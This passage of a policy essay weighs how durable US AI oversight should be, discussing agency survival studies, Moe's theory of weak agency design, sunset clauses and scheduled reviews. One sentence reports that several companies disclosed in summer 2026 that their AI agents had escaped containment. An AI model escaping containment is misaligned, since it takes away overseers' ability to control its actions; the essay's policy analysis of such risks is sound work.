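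Many of these programmes paid people, and people who receive money usually fight to keep it. That protection is less reliable than political scientists once assumed. Scheffler (2024) describes important parts of the Affordable Care Act that Congress or the courts removed with little public attention. In 2018 Congress abolished a board meant to restrain Medicare spending before it had any members, and in 2019 it repealed a tax on expensive health plans before anyone had paid it. Scheffler blames this partly on "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which the concessions that help a law pass also make it easier to undo. A delayed start, like the one in the SAFE AI Act draft, is a common concession.

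AI oversight has few obvious beneficiaries, because nobody knows which accidents it prevented. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a more recent theoretical paper, argues that even an executive order can last if it strengthens an interest group that then defends it. For AI oversight, the most likely group is the firms that test and audit models. Anthropic's contract with Accenture is already worth $1 billion. A dozen firms with contracts like that would lobby against repealing an audit requirement, but they might also lobby for expensive audits that find very little.

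### How far the numbers apply to CAISI

By Lewis's figures, CAISI had poor odds of survival in January 2025. Biden's Commerce Department had created it without a statute, and the new president came from the other party, which also controlled Congress. It survived for reasons particular to its testing agreements. One case doesn't refute an average, and CAISI may be too small to appear on Lewis's list, which leaves out offices that aren't in the manual.

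A bigger problem is that the studies measure formal endings, and an official who wants less AI oversight has easier ways to get it. Lewis treated an agency as terminated if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. CAISI has a new name and a narrower mission but has stayed inside Commerce, so it would count as surviving even if it never published another assessment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would count as surviving for the whole of 2025, although its acting head had stopped most of its work.

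The finding about statutes probably carries over, but the size of the effect may not. A law usually needs broad support to pass, and that support may be what protects the agency afterwards. If Congress put CAISI into law through a paragraph in a budget bill that few members had read, the office would have legal protection but few defenders.

### Moe's argument about agencies built to be weak

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that politicians often build agencies badly on purpose. A group that creates an agency while in power can lose that power at an election. Giving the agency's experts wide discretion would help them do the job well, but the group's opponents could later appoint different people and use the same discretion against it. So the group writes detailed rules, fixes procedures and keeps political appointees at a distance. These measures protect the agency from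 later governments but also make it slow and rigid.

Opponents of a new agency weaken its design, because the winners usually need some of their votes. They ask for split responsibilities, extra hearings and easy routes to court, hoping that the agency will struggle. adambrown.info's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, a set of notes on Moe's essay, quotes his view that structures chosen at the start are "normally far more enduring, and consequential" than later ones. Early compromises are therefore hard to repair.

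Knowt's *Bureaucracy II Politics of Bureaucratic structure* describes the Consumer Product Safety Commission as one of Moe's cases. Congress created it in 1972 and required it to invite outsiders, including manufacturers, to draft its safety standards. Its first standard, for swimming pool slides, was not issued until 1976, and a court struck down part of it two years later. Another case was workplace safety regulation, in which the Labor Department writes the rules and inspects, a separate institute does the research, an independent commission hears appeals, and states may run their own programmes.

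Moe chose the three agencies himself, so they cannot show how common this is. Lewis also pointed out that if agencies end as often as his figures suggest, their founders are making sacrifices for protection that may not work. He suggested that specific statutory wording, fixed procedures and budget devices might bind successors better. In a later article, *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, he found that agencies insulated from the president do tend to last longer than others. Much of that insulation came from rules against dismissing commissioners, which Congress can no longer count on.

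Moe's argument fits the current AI bills well. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which protects smaller developers from a stricter administration. The rule would also leave the regulator without authority over a dangerous model trained with less computing power, and developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. A threshold that officials could move in either direction would work better as regulation, but a hostile administration could more easily make it ineffective.

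### The case for making oversight last

Companies spend money on compliance only if they expect the rule to last until the work is finished. Wind power is a fairly clean example. Congress let a tax credit for new wind farms lapse at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003, and each time installations fell by roughly three-quarters or more the following year. An AI developer faces a similar choice if it is deciding in 2027 whether to rebuild its data centres so that a foreign intelligence service cannot steal its models. If it thinks the requirement will end in 2029, it will probably buy something cheaper that satisfies an auditor until then. The rule's expected lifespan matters less for cheap duties such as incident reports, and for companies that must meet California's or the EU's rules anyway.

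The stronger argument for making oversight hard to end is that a gap can have permanent consequences. A model's danger depends on what it can do and who can use it, and neither is tied to elections. If a lax administration suspends testing for two years and a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model in that time, the next administration can restore the testing but cannot get the weights back.

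Institutions are also slow to rebuild. In an essay for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock make this one of four assumptions behind a strategy they call "radical optionality". The other three are that AI could transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what its abilities and risks will be, and that some government oversight of such a technology is inevitable. They therefore argue that governments should avoid overregulating now while quickly building the staff, information channels and legal powers they may need.

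Despite its name, this is mostly an argument for durability. A government keeps its options only if the people who understand the models are still in their jobs when it needs them. If an administration closes a testing office in 2029, the one elected in 2032 will have fewer options. After several companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI agents had escaped containment, the institute's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting and investigative powers to be in place "before the next major incident".

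### The case for keeping it easy to end

Early rules may be wrong. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, argues that bad regulation adopted too soon could lock society into a brittle political and economic order. He thinks superintelligence is very likely within twenty years and takes AI-assisted bioweapons seriously. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, to join OpenAI, River Page reported in The Free Press. The move gives him an interest in the outcome, though he held these views before it. Computing thresholds offer some support for his argument. Biden adopted 10^26 operations as a stopgap in 2023, and three years later the figure was in the laws of two states and a federal bill.

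Voters also have an interest in being able to end these arrangements. If they elect a president who promised less regulation and the president cannot change an arrangement, they are left with the last majority's judgement. The usual reply is that they can also elect a Congress to change the law, which is a good argument for statutes but a weak one for a consent decree or a memorandum that no legislature approved.

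The third argument is that a lasting power passes to people its creators did not choose. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June while Fable 5 was still offline, also argues that a licensing regime lay behind the voluntary June order, and adds that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to get a model approved. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes the same order as a useful basis for a mandatory system. Keeping the arrangement permanently would give the centre some of the system it describes, but would also preserve the secrecy the foundation objected to.

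Supporters of regulation also have reason to worry about powers that are hard to end. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration cannot be trusted to oversee AI risks because it has gutted agencies and is susceptible to outside interests. Someone who agrees should hesitate to give that administration a strong power with no end date, even in the hope that a better administration will inherit it.

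The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since most of the case for durability concerns information and expertise, while most of the case for revocability concerns the power to stop a model. A duty to report accidents is hard to abuse and does limited damage if it turns out to be unnecessary, but a power to switch off a product worldwide can do a great deal of harm in one night. The two sides still disagree about when a government should take that power, because if it waits for proof that the power is needed, the proof may come from a disaster.

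### Sunset dates and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a set date unless Congress renews it. Supporters then need votes in both chambers and a president's signature to keep it, whereas without the clause opponents need them to end it. This gives Congress a regular chance to correct mistakes, but oversight can also end because nobody acted.

A programme with a lot in common with AI oversight ended because Congress didn't renew it in time. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security inspected security at chemical plants whose materials terrorists might steal, about 3,200 sites by 2023. Congress had always given the programme an end date. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and it lapsed within days. Inspectors lost their authority, and Congress still hadn't restored it two years later. A law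 protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks also lapsed, for about six weeks from 1 October 2025, because Congress was deadlocked over the budget.

Other laws expire with little visible effect. The National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* criticises the frequent funding of programmes whose statutory authorisation has run out. Congress can keep an office open by continuing to fund it, but funding cannot keep a company's legal duty in force. An expiry date is therefore a much greater threat to a reporting requirement than to CAISI's budget.

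Sunsets work better when officials want the power renewed. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, expires every few years unless Congress renews it. In April 2024 Congress extended it for only two years and tightened the rules on FBI searches, and the House came one vote short of requiring a warrant to search for Americans' messages. Without the deadline, the intelligence agencies would have had little reason to accept tighter rules.

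This suggests putting end dates on officials' powers but not on companies' duties. Congress cannot reserve a right to cancel a power by its own vote, because the Supreme Court struck down that device in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). A president who abused an open-ended power to suspend models could therefore veto a bill to repeal it. If the power had an end date, the president would need Congress to agree to renew it. A reporting duty is safer without an end date, because the same president could end it by vetoing its renewal.

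The sunset date also matters. If Trump signed a law in July 2027, a two-year sunset would fall six months after the next inauguration, when a president hostile to the law could let it lapse before it had produced much evidence. A five-year sunset would fall four months before the 2032 election. A four-year sunset would put the vote on renewal in July 2031, after a new administration had run the system for two and a half years.

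Some proposals instead set conditions for when a law starts. LawAI has published one by two writers who usually disagree about regulation. Under their "automatability trigger", a rule would take effect only once AI systems could handle compliance cheaply. In their example, a ban on exporting dangerous models would begin a month after the commerce secretary found that a tool could identify such models with error rates of at most 1%, for at most $10,000 per check. The writers admit that a deregulatory administration could delay that finding. Congress could give the decision to a technical body, or let the rule start on a fixed date if the secretary had not decided by then.

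Scheduled reviews are gentler because the law stays in force whatever the reviewers conclude. The EU's AI Act has no end date but requires the European Commission to evaluate it periodically and propose changes if needed. The proposal that the National Taxpayers Union supports would have a bipartisan commission recommend whether to continue, reorganise or eliminate selected federal agencies. Congress can ignore such a report, however. For an AI law, Congress could pair the review with a guaranteed vote, using fast procedures like those in the Congressional Review Act, so that a correction could reach the president without needing 60 votes in the Senate. That would make it easier to fix a bad threshold but also to remove a good one.
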